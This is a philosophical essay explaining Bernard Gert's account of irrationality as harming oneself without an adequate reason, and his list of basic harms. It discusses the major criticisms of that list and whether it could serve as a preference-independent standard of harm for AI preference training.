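# Irrationality as Harming Oneself Without an Adequate Reason: Bernard Gert's Account as a Standard of Harm for AI

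## Gert's theory and the problem of relying on preferences

Bernard Gert (1934–2011) was an American moral philosopher who built a theory of ethics around the idea of harm. The theory rests on an account of irrationality, in which people act irrationally when they harm themselves without an adequate reason. What counts as harm does not depend on what they want. Gert listed five basic harms (death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure) and held that every rational person avoids them unless she has a reason not to. In the published lecture *Morality versus Slogans*, Gert (1989) gave the example of someone who cuts off an arm to win a quarter in a bet. On his account, this is irrational even if the person wants the quarter more than the arm.

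Gert's account is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A system trained this way learns what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of things that hurt them. Several researchers have therefore looked for a standard of harm that does not depend on approval, and Gert's list is one candidate.

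### Gert and common morality

Gert grew up in Ohio, took his doctorate at Cornell University in 1962 and taught at Dartmouth College from 1959 to 2009, longer than anyone else had, according to McGee, in *In Memoriam--Bernard Gert*. He was also a scholar of Thomas Hobbes and placed his own theory in Hobbes's tradition. Much of his work concerned medicine. He helped to found the ethics committee at Dartmouth's hospital, and his son Joshua, also a philosopher, recalled in The Dartmouth's *Longest-serving prof. Gert dies at 77 in N.C* (2012) that his father thought moral theories "pointless unless they could be applied". Gert told an audience that every moral disagreement he had met in seven years on a hospital committee came down to a disagreement about the facts. Hospital staff share a training and a purpose, so this is weaker evidence about people in general than he seems to have thought.

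Gert first set out the theory in *The Moral Rules* (1970) and spent more than thirty years rewriting it. He published an enlarged version, *Morality*, in 1988. In the fullest version, *Morality: Its Nature and Justification*, Gert (1998) added a chapter on reasons, including what makes one reason better than another, and a chapter on when people may justifiably break a moral rule. *Common Morality: Deciding What to Do* (2004) is shorter, and Gert (2009) called it an abbreviation of the bigger book in *Common Morality*, a lecture to a United Nations conference. Ernst Tugendhat, in a volume of critical essays summarised in Wordtrade's *Ethics*, argued that Gert had conceded too much to his critics in revising the theory.

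Gert used "common morality" to mean the moral system that thoughtful people already use, mostly without being able to state it, much as speakers use the grammar of their language. It has ten rules. Five forbid causing the basic harms, which are death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving, cheating, breaking promises, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty, which lead to the same harms less directly. Morality also encourages, but does not require, people to follow moral ideals such as relieving pain. None of the rules is absolute. *Common Morality*, Stratton-Lake's (2005) review of the 2004 book, sets out Gert's test for exceptions. A person first describes the case by its morally relevant features, then compares the results of everyone knowing that people may break the rule in such cases with the results of everyone knowing that they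 may not. A doctor may therefore cause pain to save the life of a patient who consents, since every rational person would publicly allow it. If the patient refuses, rational people can disagree. Gert justified the whole system by asking what rational people would accept if they wanted agreement with all other moral agents and relied only on beliefs that all rational people share, which excludes religious, national and scientific beliefs. He argued that they would all endorse common morality because it protects them from harms that none of them wants to suffer.

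### Three ways to say what is bad for someone

Rules against harm are only as definite as the notion of harm beneath them. Philosophers disagree about what makes something bad for a person, and for present purposes three answers matter: that she wants to avoid it, that she would want to avoid it if she were informed, and that it stands on a list. (Hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count, can pass for a very short list.)

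The appeal to actual preferences owes much of its influence to economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry recounts that economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences revealed by choices, because anyone can observe choices, whereas pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people. The entry also gives an example that shows a problem with this view. A boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and at that moment wants to pull the trigger in revenge. It is very hard to believe that his life would go better if he got what he wanted.

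Philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton turned to informed preferences instead. Their approach deals well with ignorance. Someone who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may choose to stay only because he knows nothing of life as a cook or a gardener, and what he would choose if he knew more is arguably a better guide to his good. The approach has more trouble with strange wants that survive full information. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, while others think the case refutes the approach.

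On a list account, certain things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Most of these lists consist of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, but Gert's is a short list that begins from harms.

The three standards give different results in an everyday case. Anna, an amateur runner, has a sore shin in the week before a race and thinks it is a bruise. The bone actually has a hairline crack, and racing on it will break it. She also has a worn knee, which running is slowly making stiff and painful. She knows all there is to know about the knee, since her doctor has explained it and she has watched her father live with the same condition, and she does not mind it. If Anna's actual wants determine what is bad for her, neither racing nor the worn knee is bad for her, but missing the race would be. If her informed wants determine it, racing is bad for her, because she would withdraw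 as soon as she saw the X-ray, but the knee still is not. Both are bad for her according to Gert's list, because a broken shin and a stiff, painful knee involve pain and disability whether she minds them or not.

Defenders of preferences could reply that Anna presumably wants her legs whole as well as wanting to race, so her actual wants already count against racing. That is fair, though anyone who infers her wants from her choices will find only that she entered the race. Defenders could also insist that she would mind the pain in her knee if she truly grasped what twenty years of it are like. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in a person's preferences determines what counts as "full information", so whoever applies the test must bring in a judgement about human flourishing from elsewhere. If we count Anna as informed only once she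 minds the pain, we have decided the case by the badness of pain rather than by her preferences.

Lists are also criticized as élitist because they imply that something can be good or bad for people who neither enjoy it nor care about it. One answer, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. A person can believe that the worn-out knee is bad for Anna and also that nobody may interfere with her running. Gert's account also doesn't make Anna irrational merely for harming herself. The pleasure she takes in running may be an adequate reason for wearing out her knee, and losing that pleasure by giving up running is itself a harm on Gert's list.

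### Preference training

Preference training means adjusting an AI model toward the answers that judges rate more highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers begin with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which has already learned to predict text and imitate good sample answers. They show people two of its answers to the same request and ask which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons help because people are inconsistent when they score answers one at a time. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, giving higher scores to the kind people chose. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In some versions, another AI model replaces the human judges.

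Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, which is that a person picks option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β × U(*c*)). U(*c*) is the option's expected value to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With two answers and β set at 1, people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time when the scores differ by one point, and about 88 per cent when they differ by two. Training uses the same assumption to infer the gap in scores from people's choices.

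Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether she can race on her sore shin. One answer tells her to have it examined first, and the other recommends tape and wishes her luck. If 73 per cent of judges prefer the cheerful answer, it scores one point higher than the cautious one, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. The score doesn't reflect what happened to Anna's leg or why the judges preferred the cheerful answer, so it would be the same if they had chosen it for its accuracy.

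Edelman and colleagues argue more generally that a ranking of options mixes people's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and offers no way to tell them apart. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), preferences may also be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (formed when people reduce their wants to fit poor circumstances). The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that human feedback is noisy and differs from one judge to another. Noise is probably a smaller problem than mistakes that most judges share, because more data will average out much of the noise but won't correct those mistakes.

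A developer can instruct the judges to mark down harmful answers, but the judges then need to know what harm is, and the standard comes from the instructions rather than from their approval. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, expects that relying on informed preferences instead would spare AI systems many errors caused by limited information and poor reasoning, but would do little about self-harming preferences. He argues that an AI aligned with people's objective interests would not assist in self-harm, and he thinks disagreement about the nature of well-being is relatively narrow.

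Other critics of preference training would do without a list. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, proposes training directly for longer-term outcomes because short-run satisfaction may not track them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow norms that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. Both proposals still need some idea of harm, the first to identify which long-term outcomes are bad and the second to establish what the norms should protect people from. Gert's list is attractive here because it is short, and people can agree that pain and disability are bad without agreeing on what makes a life go well. AI researchers have also begun to use his work. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) includes a set of moral dilemmas labelled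 with his ten rules.

Whether the list can serve as a standard of harm for AI depends on three questions. The first is what the standard is, including which reasons can make it rational to accept a harm. The second is how independent it is of preferences, since Gert identified the harms by what rational people avoid and allowed those people to rank them differently. The third is whether it is universal and rich enough to guide systems that talk with people from every culture, often about troubles such as loneliness or humiliation that do not appear on the list by name.

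## When an action is irrational

To find out whether an action is irrational on Gert's account, one asks two questions in a fixed order.

1. Will the action cause the person who does it one of the five basic harms, or significantly raise her risk of one? If not, the action is rationally allowed, and she needs no reason for it.
2. If it will, is there an adequate reason for it? A reason, in Gert's sense, is that the action will avoid a harm or gain a good for someone, and it is adequate if that benefit makes up for the harm she suffers. With an adequate reason the action is rationally allowed. Without one it is irrational.

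Small harms don't make an action irrational. In the 1998 version of Gert's definition, as Chang sets it out in *Two Conceptions of Reasons for Action*, the pain must be more than trivial, so accepting a pinprick needs no justification.

Gert's examples show how the questions work. A man stands in the path of a speeding truck because he has bet someone a dollar that he won't jump aside. Staying there risks death, so he needs a reason. The dollar gives him one, since it will buy somebody a little pleasure, but that reason is far from adequate, so staying is irrational. If he instead jumps in front of the truck to save a child, he takes the same risk, but saving the child's life is an adequate reason. In that case, both jumping and staying on the pavement are rationally allowed.

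On another day a friend urges him to come to the gym and get stronger, and he says he doesn't feel like it. Staying home for the evening doesn't harm him, so he needs no better explanation.

Gert told his 1988 audience that a man who kills himself to make an enemy suffer is irrational. His case differs from the bet because he has no reason at all. The thought of the enemy's suffering may be a powerful motive, but a reason has to be a benefit to somebody. If his death also protected his family from the enemy, he would have a reason, though it might not be adequate. According to *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, a set of course notes on the 2004 book, a desire supplies a reason only if satisfying it brings someone a benefit, such as pleasure, or reduces a harm.

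### Why irrationality comes first

Gert defined irrational action first, because he thought that rational actions have nothing in common except that they are not irrational. Chang collects some of his examples. It is rational to wear pink, to cheer for a team or to turn a charity away. Given a good enough reason, it is also rational to have a root canal or to give up being able to wiggle one's ears. Many other philosophers begin with rational action, which they might define as action that best satisfies a person's desires, and count whatever falls short of it as irrational. Gert's approach also allows more than one option to be rational, so a person with a free afternoon could rationally read, swim or sleep.

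For Gert, to call an action irrational is to say that nobody should do it, and many people would take that as grounds for overruling a patient's decision. He therefore wanted a definition on which no responsible person could seriously ask "Why not act irrationally?" According to Wordtrade's summary, which follows Gert's own, he turned this demand into a test. A definition fails if it would ever let someone advise herself or a person she cares about to act irrationally. Suppose we define an irrational action as one that goes against the agent's strongest desire. A man who wants to win a quarter more than he wants to keep his arm would then be irrational to keep the arm. Any friend would advise him to keep it, and so to act irrationally, which means the definition fails.

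Gert's formal definition uses the same idea. An action is irrational if every fully informed rational person would urge the people she cares about, herself included, not to do it. On its own this looks circular, since it defines irrational actions in terms of rational people. The list of harms solves this, because anyone can check whether an action risks death or disability without first deciding who is rational. This doesn't settle whether those five harms are the right ones. Gert thought that children learn the definition and the list together. When parents warn them that they will burn themselves, the words describe a harm and the tone makes clear that they are not to do it.

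Robert Audi, who contributed to the volume of critical essays on Gert, accepted the general approach but thought it left something out. Rationality might be a positive status that comes in degrees, and a person might do a sensible thing for a reason unrelated to why it is sensible. For example, a patient might take the right pill because he thinks its colour is lucky. This is rationally allowed under Gert's two questions, but most people would hesitate to call it rational. Audi seems right about how we praise decisions. But nobody would want to stop the patient from taking the pill, and Gert wanted the concept of irrationality to pick out what people should be stopped or dissuaded from doing.

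### Harm to oneself, benefit to anyone

An action needs a reason only if it may harm the agent, but a benefit to anyone can be that reason. Gert called this the hybrid character of rationality. A firefighter who enters a burning house needs a reason because she may die, and saving the strangers inside is as good a reason as saving her own life would be. The strength of a reason depends on how much harm the action would avoid or how much good it would bring, not on who benefits or how strongly the agent feels.

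Simpler accounts give odd results. If only benefits to oneself could justify a sacrifice, the firefighter would be irrational unless she expected some reward. If harm to anyone made an action need a reason, people who ignore a good charity's appeal because they can't be bothered might be irrational, when they seem merely ungenerous. On the hybrid account, what the firefighter and these people do is rationally allowed. When someone's moral duty conflicts with her own interest, she may also follow either without being irrational. It can even be rational to act immorally against one's own interest, as when an official risks prison by rigging a contract to help his children.

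Gert accepted that, on his account, a vandal who hurts other people for no reason and is sure he won't be caught is not irrational. Shelly Kagan argued in the same volume that Gert had not shown that we are free, rationally or morally, to refuse to help others. The disagreement depends on how the word "irrational" is used. Someone who applies it to every failure to respond to good reasons will side with Kagan. Gert reserved it for actions one would never advise a friend to take, and people do sometimes advise friends to look after themselves first.

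Chang accepts the hybrid structure but rejects the notion of a reason that Gert built on it. For Gert, a reason can turn an otherwise irrational action into a rational one. Chang calls this a "toggle" and thinks reasons are more like weights. In her example, the prospect of saving one's teeth makes the pain of a root canal rational to accept. If the nitrous oxide would also help the patient understand Hegel, as it did for William James, that wouldn't justify the root canal by itself, but it would still count slightly in favour. People can also have reasons for actions that need none, as when a chess player drums his fingers to unnerve his opponent. Chang is probably right about the ordinary notion of a reason, but little in the two-question test has to change. The second question can be whether all the benefits together are weighty enough.

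### Avoiding harms and seeking goods

It is irrational to fail to avoid a harm without a reason, but a person needs no reason to pass up a good. Someone who isn't in the mood for a funny film can rationally skip it, even though he would have enjoyed it. Gert explained this difference by saying that a person can have enough of a good and not care to get more, whereas harms motivate rational people far more strongly. However, it is irrational to go out of one's way to avoid a good, or to give one up, without a reason. For example, a man who skips the gym on a whim isn't acting irrationally, but he would be if he had a doctor weaken his arms for no reason.

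Another critic, David Copp, asked whether it is sometimes irrational not to seek goods. Most of us would call it irrational for a woman to let a winning lottery ticket expire because she doesn't feel like walking to the shop. Gert could answer that the money was already as good as hers, so she has lost the freedom it would have given her. This answer is plausible, but it makes her irrationality depend on where we draw the line between losing something and failing to gain it.

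The gym example depends on the same distinction. A fit man who stays home gives up only some extra strength. But a patient who skips her exercises after a knee operation may never walk properly again, so she risks a disability and needs a reason. With health, a person's normal condition usually makes it clear whether they are losing something or only forgoing a gain. It is less clear with money or education. A teenager who drops out of school for no particular reason may be losing freedom or merely declining to acquire more of it, and Gert's definition doesn't settle which.

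### What people believe and what is true

Anna, the runner with the sore shin, thinks she has a bruise, but racing will break the bone. In his later work, Gert distinguishes between objectively and personally irrational actions. An action is objectively irrational if it will harm the agent, or is likely to, and there is no adequate reason for it. It is personally irrational if the agent believes it will harm her and does not believe she has an adequate reason for it. Unless something important depends on the race, running it is objectively irrational for Anna. It isn't personally irrational, because as far as she knows she is risking only some soreness, and she expects to enjoy herself. If she saw the X-ray and raced anyway for the same modest pleasure, which she didn't think was worth a broken leg, her action would be irrational in both senses.

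The British philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) drew a similar contrast, tying reasons to facts and rationality to beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. A patient who doesn't know that a dangerous treatment would save his life has most reason to take it, but would be irrational to do so. Gert speaks of irrationality whether an action is judged by the facts or by the person's beliefs, and marks the difference with an adjective.

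This distinction affects how to help someone. A person whose action is only objectively irrational mainly needs information, so a friend who shows Anna the X-ray has probably done enough. Someone whose action is personally irrational already believes she is hurting herself without an adequate reason, so telling her so may achieve little.

Delusions are a harder case. Gert's son Joshua imagined believing that he could fly and jumping off the roof of his apartment building. He would expect no harm, so by the definition above the jump is not personally irrational, which seems wrong. Miller's *Brute Rationality*, a review of Joshua's 2004 book of the same name, describes Joshua's alternative. An action is subjectively irrational if it comes from a state that normally makes people more likely to do objectively irrational things, and that does so by distorting how they form intentions from their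 evidence and beliefs. Jumping because of a delusion clearly meets this definition. Miller objects that subjective rationality should depend on the reasons a person has from her own point of view, and that when we say the jumper *should* have known better, we are judging him by an objective standard. Miller may be right, but a definition that doesn't count the jump as irrational would be of little use to the jumper's doctors.

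### Acting against one's own judgement

Stratton-Lake agrees with Gert that people who knowingly harm themselves for no good reason are irrational. But he thinks people are also irrational whenever they act against their own view of what they ought to do, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will, whether or not it harms them. Suppose a man believes he ought to visit a sick neighbour and has nothing else to do, but watches television instead. He suffers no harm, so on Gert's account he needs no reason and his choice is rationally allowed. Gert could reply that guilt is painful, but some people would feel none. Something still seems wrong with the man besides a lack of kindness, because he isn't doing what he himself thinks he should.

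The objection threatens Gert's definition and also his attempt to show that acting morally is never irrational. Suppose a gang member sincerely believes that he ought to kill a rival in revenge, but can't bring himself to do it when the moment comes. If Stratton-Lake is right, the gang member's failure to kill is both moral and irrational.

Gert's best reply is that "irrational" covers two faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes structural rationality, or having beliefs and intentions that fit together, from substantive rationality, or responding to good reasons. The man in front of the television is structurally irrational because he believes he ought to go and doesn't intend to. Gert's definition concerns the substantive kind. He could easily concede that the man is structurally irrational, since he accepted that "irrational" has several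 uses and claimed only to define the most basic one.

Gert would still have to show that his sense of "irrational" is the more basic one, and his test about advice helps. The encyclopedia describes an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. If she doesn't intend to do it, her attitudes are incoherent, but nobody who cared about her would advise her to make them coherent by going ahead. It therefore makes sense to ask "Why be coherent?", which philosophers have found hard to answer, whereas it makes no sense to ask for a reason to do what there is most reason to do.

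The activist's case also raises the question of what coherence requires. On what philosophers call the narrow-scope formulation, if she believes that she ought to do something, rationality requires her to intend it. This has the absurd result that a crazy belief can create a requirement to wipe out humanity. On the wide-scope formulation, rationality requires only that she not hold the belief without the intention, and she can comply by dropping the belief. If the wide-scope formulation is correct, Stratton-Lake's conclusion about actions doesn't follow. Sparing his rival was not irrational in itself, because the gang member's fault was to show restraint while still believing in revenge, and he can correct it by giving up that belief.

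Defenders of the narrow-scope version reply that it seems less rational to drop a belief merely because one lacks the matching intention than to act on it. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, answers that akrasia is never rational, but that a person's reluctance can be a reasonable ground for mistrusting her own judgement, and so for abandoning it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly went further, arguing that a person is sometimes more rational for acting against her best judgement than for following it. In a comment below *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post that defends Arpaly, the blogger gives the example of a new mother who decides while depressed that she ought to abandon her baby, and whose attachment to the child stops her. Hinchman would say that the mother becomes rational only when she gives up the judgement. Gert doesn't need to settle that dispute,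 because a friend would want her to change her mind but would still tell her to keep the baby if she couldn't.

Zimmerman (2009), in *A Conflict in Common-Sense Moral Psychology*, also concludes that knowingly acting against the weight of reasons is not always irrational. But his argument is awkward support for Gert because it starts from the claim that ordinary thinking about morality and rationality is inconsistent, while Gert believed he was describing a coherent everyday concept.

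Joshua Gert's definition suggests a different reply, which keeps more of Stratton-Lake's intuition. People who regularly ignore their own judgement are likely to end up hurting themselves, since much of that judgement concerns their health, safety and money. Weakness of will may therefore be a state that normally leads to objectively irrational actions. If so, an evening of television that results from it would be subjectively irrational even though it does no harm. But then an action could be irrational without harming the agent or seeming to her likely to, and the first of Gert's two questions would no longer be enough to show that an action isn't irrational.

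## The list of harms and goods, and what supports it

Gert's two questions are no more precise than the five items on his list, and he used some of those words more broadly than most people do. His encyclopedia entry *Value and Healthcare* explains what each harm covers. *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, his chapter on professional ethics, adds notes to the rules against causing those harms.

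### What the five harms cover

Death means the permanent loss of consciousness. A patient whose heart still beats but who will never wake has already suffered this harm, and anyone who deliberately puts a person in that state breaks the rule against killing. Since everybody dies eventually, an action can do this harm only by causing a death that was avoidable at the time. General anaesthesia is not death, because the patient wakes up, but choosing to undergo it still requires a reason, because consciousness is one of the basic goods.

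Pain includes mental pain, such as anxiety, and other unpleasant feelings. Nausea, grief and shame all count as long as the person feels them, so the list already covers much of what people call emotional harm. Loss of pleasure is a separate harm, and depression can involve either. A depressed patient who is wretched all day is in pain, while one who feels little but no longer enjoys food, music or company has lost pleasure without being in pain.

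Disability is the loss of a physical, mental or volitional ability. A woman with a severe phobia of lifts, for example, can walk and knows that the lift is safe, but she can't bring herself to step in. She lacks a volitional ability, and Gert counts that as a disability just as he counts a paralysed leg.

Loss of freedom is broader still. It includes losing the resources or the opportunity to act, so a thief who empties a woman's bank account takes away some of her freedom even though she can still go where she likes. It also includes losing freedom from being acted upon. A man who strokes a sleeping stranger's hair deprives her of this freedom, even if he causes her no pain and frustrates none of her plans. Gert also held that patients lose some freedom to make rational decisions when nobody tells them which hospitals and doctors get the best results.

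Disability and loss of freedom can have the same effect, since a broken leg and a locked door both keep a person in a room. They differ in whether the obstacle is part of the person or part of her surroundings. A wheelchair user at the foot of a staircase has a disability and also lacks the freedom to enter the building, which a ramp would give him. Which of the two a harm is called seldom affects whether an action is irrational, because a person needs a reason to accept either one.

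Loss of pleasure includes losing sources of pleasure. If a neighbour digs up a man's beloved garden while the man is abroad, the man is harmed even before he hears about it.

The four basic goods are consciousness, ability, freedom and pleasure. Every harm on the list except pain is the loss of one of these goods. In his 1988 talk, Gert left consciousness off the list of goods, so death had no corresponding good either.

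Under Gert's definitions, nothing can be both a harm and a good, because all rational people avoid a harm unless they have a reason not to, and no rational person avoids a good without a reason. Surgery is neither, though it causes pain, which is a harm, and may restore an ability, which is a good. Most things are likewise neither harms nor goods in themselves. Gert gave the example of books, which people need no special reason to pick up.

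### Disease, punishment, health and wealth

Everyone regards disease and punishment as bad and health and wealth as good, but none of them is on Gert's lists. He thought they could all be derived from the basic items.

Gert's general term for diseases and injuries is "malady". A person has a malady if her own condition causes her a basic harm or significantly raises her risk of one. A broken leg is a malady because it causes pain and disability. High blood pressure is a malady even in a patient who feels well, because it makes a stroke more likely. The definition distinguishes a person's condition from her surroundings, so a prisoner doesn't have a malady just because her cell deprives her of freedom.

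This way of defining illness affects what counts as a mental disorder. Gert (1992), in *A Sex Caused Inconsistency in DSM-III-R*, argued that the American manual of mental disorders then in use was inconsistent. Its general definition of a mental disorder required some harm or an increased risk of harm, but its definition of paraphilias (unusual sexual interests) required only deviance. A man who is aroused by wearing women's clothes, and is neither distressed nor hindered by it, could have a disorder under the definition of paraphilias but not under the general one. Gert defended the general definition, under which being unusual is not enough to make someone ill.

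Punishments also match the list easily. Authorities have executed people, flogged them, cut off their hands and locked them up, and parents take away a teenager's phone. A fine reduces a person's freedom by taking away money. Ordering a man who likes hats to wear a green one would hardly be a punishment unless the hat embarrassed him, and then the harm would be mental pain.

Health consists largely of having one's abilities, being free of pain and not being at high risk of death. Wealth provides freedom and sources of pleasure, which is why money isn't a basic good. A castaway who will never be rescued can throw away a suitcase of banknotes on a whim without being irrational, because he loses no freedom or pleasure by doing so.

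Gert derived a notion of value in the same way. A medical treatment is valuable if it leads to less harm or more of the basic goods, whether or not anyone realises it. Some treatments that misinformed people value have no value in this sense. Moral virtues such as honesty and kindness count as virtues because people suffer less harm when they are widespread.

These derivations support the list, since a few items account for a great many judgements. But the items are broad, which makes the derivations easier. Once freedom includes money, opportunity, information and not being touched, we should expect most familiar misfortunes to fit somewhere on the list.

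### Why Gert gives a list instead of a formula

On the usual formula, people act rationally when they best satisfy their desires overall, whatever those desires are. *Value and Healthcare* describes a man who, even after full consideration, wants to kill himself in the most painful way possible more than he wants everything else put together. On this formula, it would be rational for him to study biology to find the best method. Nobody would recommend this to a person they cared about, so the formula fails Gert's test about advice.

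A defender might restrict the formula to people without mental disorders. Gert replied that a purely formal account can't make this restriction. It seems to reintroduce content, because it requires a definition of mental disorder, which on his view must mention harm.

Gert thought that an account of irrationality needs both a function and a content. The function of calling an action irrational is to mark it as something not to do. The content is the list of harms and goods, which we use to identify those actions. Someone who knew only the function would know that people should avoid irrational actions, but not which actions are irrational. The list alone would let him pick out every action that risks pain or disability, but he wouldn't see why anyone should care.

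Reasons, too, must be limited in content if they are to distinguish rational from irrational self-harm. If a mere desire were enough, a man could justify cutting off his right arm by saying that he wanted to. Gert adds that correctly believing that losing the arm would make him asymmetrical wouldn't justify it either. Saving his life from a spreading cancer would, because death is on the list of harms.

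On Gert's view, parents' warnings teach a child the function and the content together. According to Wordtrade, he thought parents later teach her about exceptions. If she is about to do something that may hurt her, they ask for a reason and accept only certain kinds. They may accept "I was trying to help my brother", but they won't accept "I felt like it".

This is a plausible account of how people acquire the concept, but parents use the same stern tone to teach table manners and religious taboos. A child taught never to step on a prayer mat hasn't learned that stepping on one is a sixth kind of harm. Gert needs a further test to separate the harms from everything else parents forbid, and his definition of harm is supposed to provide it.

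### The charge of circularity

Gert defines harms as the things that all rational persons avoid unless they have a reason not to. Taken literally, the definition would require a survey, but he thought this impossible because it would have to cover every rational person. A survey would also give the wrong results, since rational people sometimes act irrationally when they are terrified or overcome by emotion. He therefore added that the definition covers only what people avoid *insofar as they are acting rationally*.

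This addition makes the definition look circular. Chang mentions circularity as one of the potential problems with his definition of irrationality, and notes that he discussed some of these problems himself. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A harm is something that people who are acting rationally avoid unless they have a reason not to.
2. People are acting rationally if they are not acting irrationally.
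3. People act irrationally if they cause themselves a harm without an adequate reason.

Together, these three statements amount to little more than that harms are what people avoid when they are avoiding harms. Almost any list would satisfy them. Suppose someone adds books to Gert's five items. Anyone who opens a novel without a reason now counts as irrational, so all rational persons avoid books unless they have a reason not to, and books therefore count as a harm. The three statements give no grounds for rejecting this addition.

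Gert's best answer is that he asked people to check the list for themselves rather than deriving it from the definition. In the 1988 talk he described a harm as something you would always avoid for yourself or your friends unless you had some reason not to, and then read out the list to see whether his audience agreed. He admitted that he had "no argument at all" that everyone would. If someone understood the list and still rejected it, he had nothing more to say to them. This procedure does rule out the crank's list, because people would warn a friend against something that would blind her but not against novels.

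The support for the list is therefore the agreement itself. Gert's comparison of morality with grammar suggests how to reconcile this with his view that no survey could establish what all rational persons avoid. A grammarian doesn't need to interview every speaker of English to know that "cat the sat" is wrong. He proposes a rule, and any competent speaker can check it against her own sense of the language.

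If Gert dismissed everyone who rejected the list as irrational, agreement among competent people would be guaranteed and would prove nothing. In *Value and Healthcare* he points out that people who fail to avoid the harms for a long time, without reasons, would receive a psychiatric diagnosis. This is weak support, because the definition of mental disorder he had defended in 1992 already required harm. His appeal to agreement among moral agents, meaning everyone we hold responsible for their actions, is stronger because we can usually tell who they are without first asking what they avoid. A responsible adult who saw nothing to avoid in blindness or agony would then be evidence against Gert's claim.

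### Carson's criticism

Gert defined harm by what rational persons avoid because he thought an account independent of their attitudes couldn't explain why all rational persons avoid harms. He disliked the phrase "intrinsic evil" because it suggests that something could be bad regardless of those attitudes.

Carson (2001), in *Gert on rationality, intrinsic value, and the overridingness of morality*, objects that Gert's definition of rationality depends on begging important questions about moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist about the badness of pain could say that people avoid agony because they recognise that it is bad, much as they avoid a rotten floorboard because they recognise that it won't hold them. On this view the badness explains the avoidance, so the definition doesn't need to mention avoidance. Gert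 could ask how people detect badness and why detecting it motivates them. These questions are hard for realists, but they don't show that realism is false, so Carson's objection seems fair. It is a greater problem for Gert's explanation of the list than for the list itself, since a realist can accept all five harms.

Carson also argues that Gert doesn't adequately defend giving priority to avoiding harms over seeking goods. Suppose a man has never enjoyed music, and his doctor offers him a free and safe pill that would let him enjoy it for the rest of his life. He declines because he can't be bothered to swallow it. He loses nothing he already had, so by the list he needs no reason to refuse. Gert's formal definition, however, depends on whether every informed rational person would advise against refusing, and most friends would surely urge him to take the pill. Gert could reply that a few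 friends wouldn't mind either way, which is enough to make refusing rational. That may be true of music, but it is harder to believe for larger goods.

### Joshua Gert's repair

Gert's son Joshua kept most of the theory but changed what supports it. In *Brute Rationality*, as Miller reports, he defines an action as objectively irrational if virtually everyone would regard it as irrational, given full information about its nontrivial consequences. Because the definition refers to virtually everyone rather than rational persons, we no longer need to know who is rational to apply it, and a few people with unusual reactions don't affect the result.

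The list then becomes a claim about which actions the definition picks out. Joshua argues that these actions are in fact the ones that expose the agent to a nontrivial risk of premature death or of nontrivial pain, disability, or loss of freedom or pleasure, without a good enough chance of a compensating benefit to someone. On this approach the list could be wrong. If informed people also regarded some other kind of sacrifice as irrational, the list would need another item.

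The definition of "irrational" still contains the word itself, so Joshua explains what it means to regard an action as irrational. People regard an action as irrational when they see no consequences that could allow anyone to sincerely advise another person to do it, and believe there are none. Most people can't see how anyone could sincerely advise cutting off an arm for a quarter. But Joshua notes that the philosopher Peter Singer has sincerely recommended letting one's own family suffer for the sake of strangers, so doing this isn't irrational, even though many people would refuse.

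Miller objects that this is far too permissive. He can imagine a depraved or mentally ill person sincerely advising almost anything, including mass murder. If everyone else can imagine this too, nobody regards any action as irrational, so no action is irrational by Joshua's definition. Joshua can't limit the advisers to sensible people without relying on a standard of good sense, which his definition was supposed to provide. Miller also complains that Joshua doesn't explain what counts as full information, although other philosophers have proposed quite different criteria for it.

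The objection about advisers is right about the wording, but we may be able to change the wording and keep the idea. We could call an action irrational if virtually nobody who knew its consequences would sincerely advise a person they cared about to do it. A single deranged adviser would then make no difference. Neither would the sincere advice of a tiny minority of sane people, though Joshua wanted it to count. The worry about full information is less serious here than it was for informed preferences, because people need to know the consequences of only one action, not what every possible life would be like. But they still need some way to decide which consequences are trivial.

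### Learning "harm" like a colour word

Joshua later offered a deeper explanation of the agreement. According to Schueler's review of Joshua's 2012 book *Normative Bedrock*, he treats "harm" and "irrational" as response-dependent concepts, whose consistent use depends on responses that nearly all human beings share.

His model is colour. A child learns the word "yellow" when someone points to a lemon and calls it yellow. This works because human eyes respond to lemons in much the same way. Since the responses are so uniform, we speak of yellow as a property of the lemon and not of the viewer. If someone sees the lemon differently, we conclude that he is colour-blind or the light is odd. People's responses to the causes of pain vary more, so we think of pain as a state of the person who feels it.

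Joshua argues that people learn "harm" and "irrational" in a similar way, though often from examples that others give them. A child can learn from a warning or a story that losing a hand would be a harm. Neither concept has a definition in simpler terms, so he thinks no philosophical justification for using it is possible or necessary, which is what he means by "bedrock".

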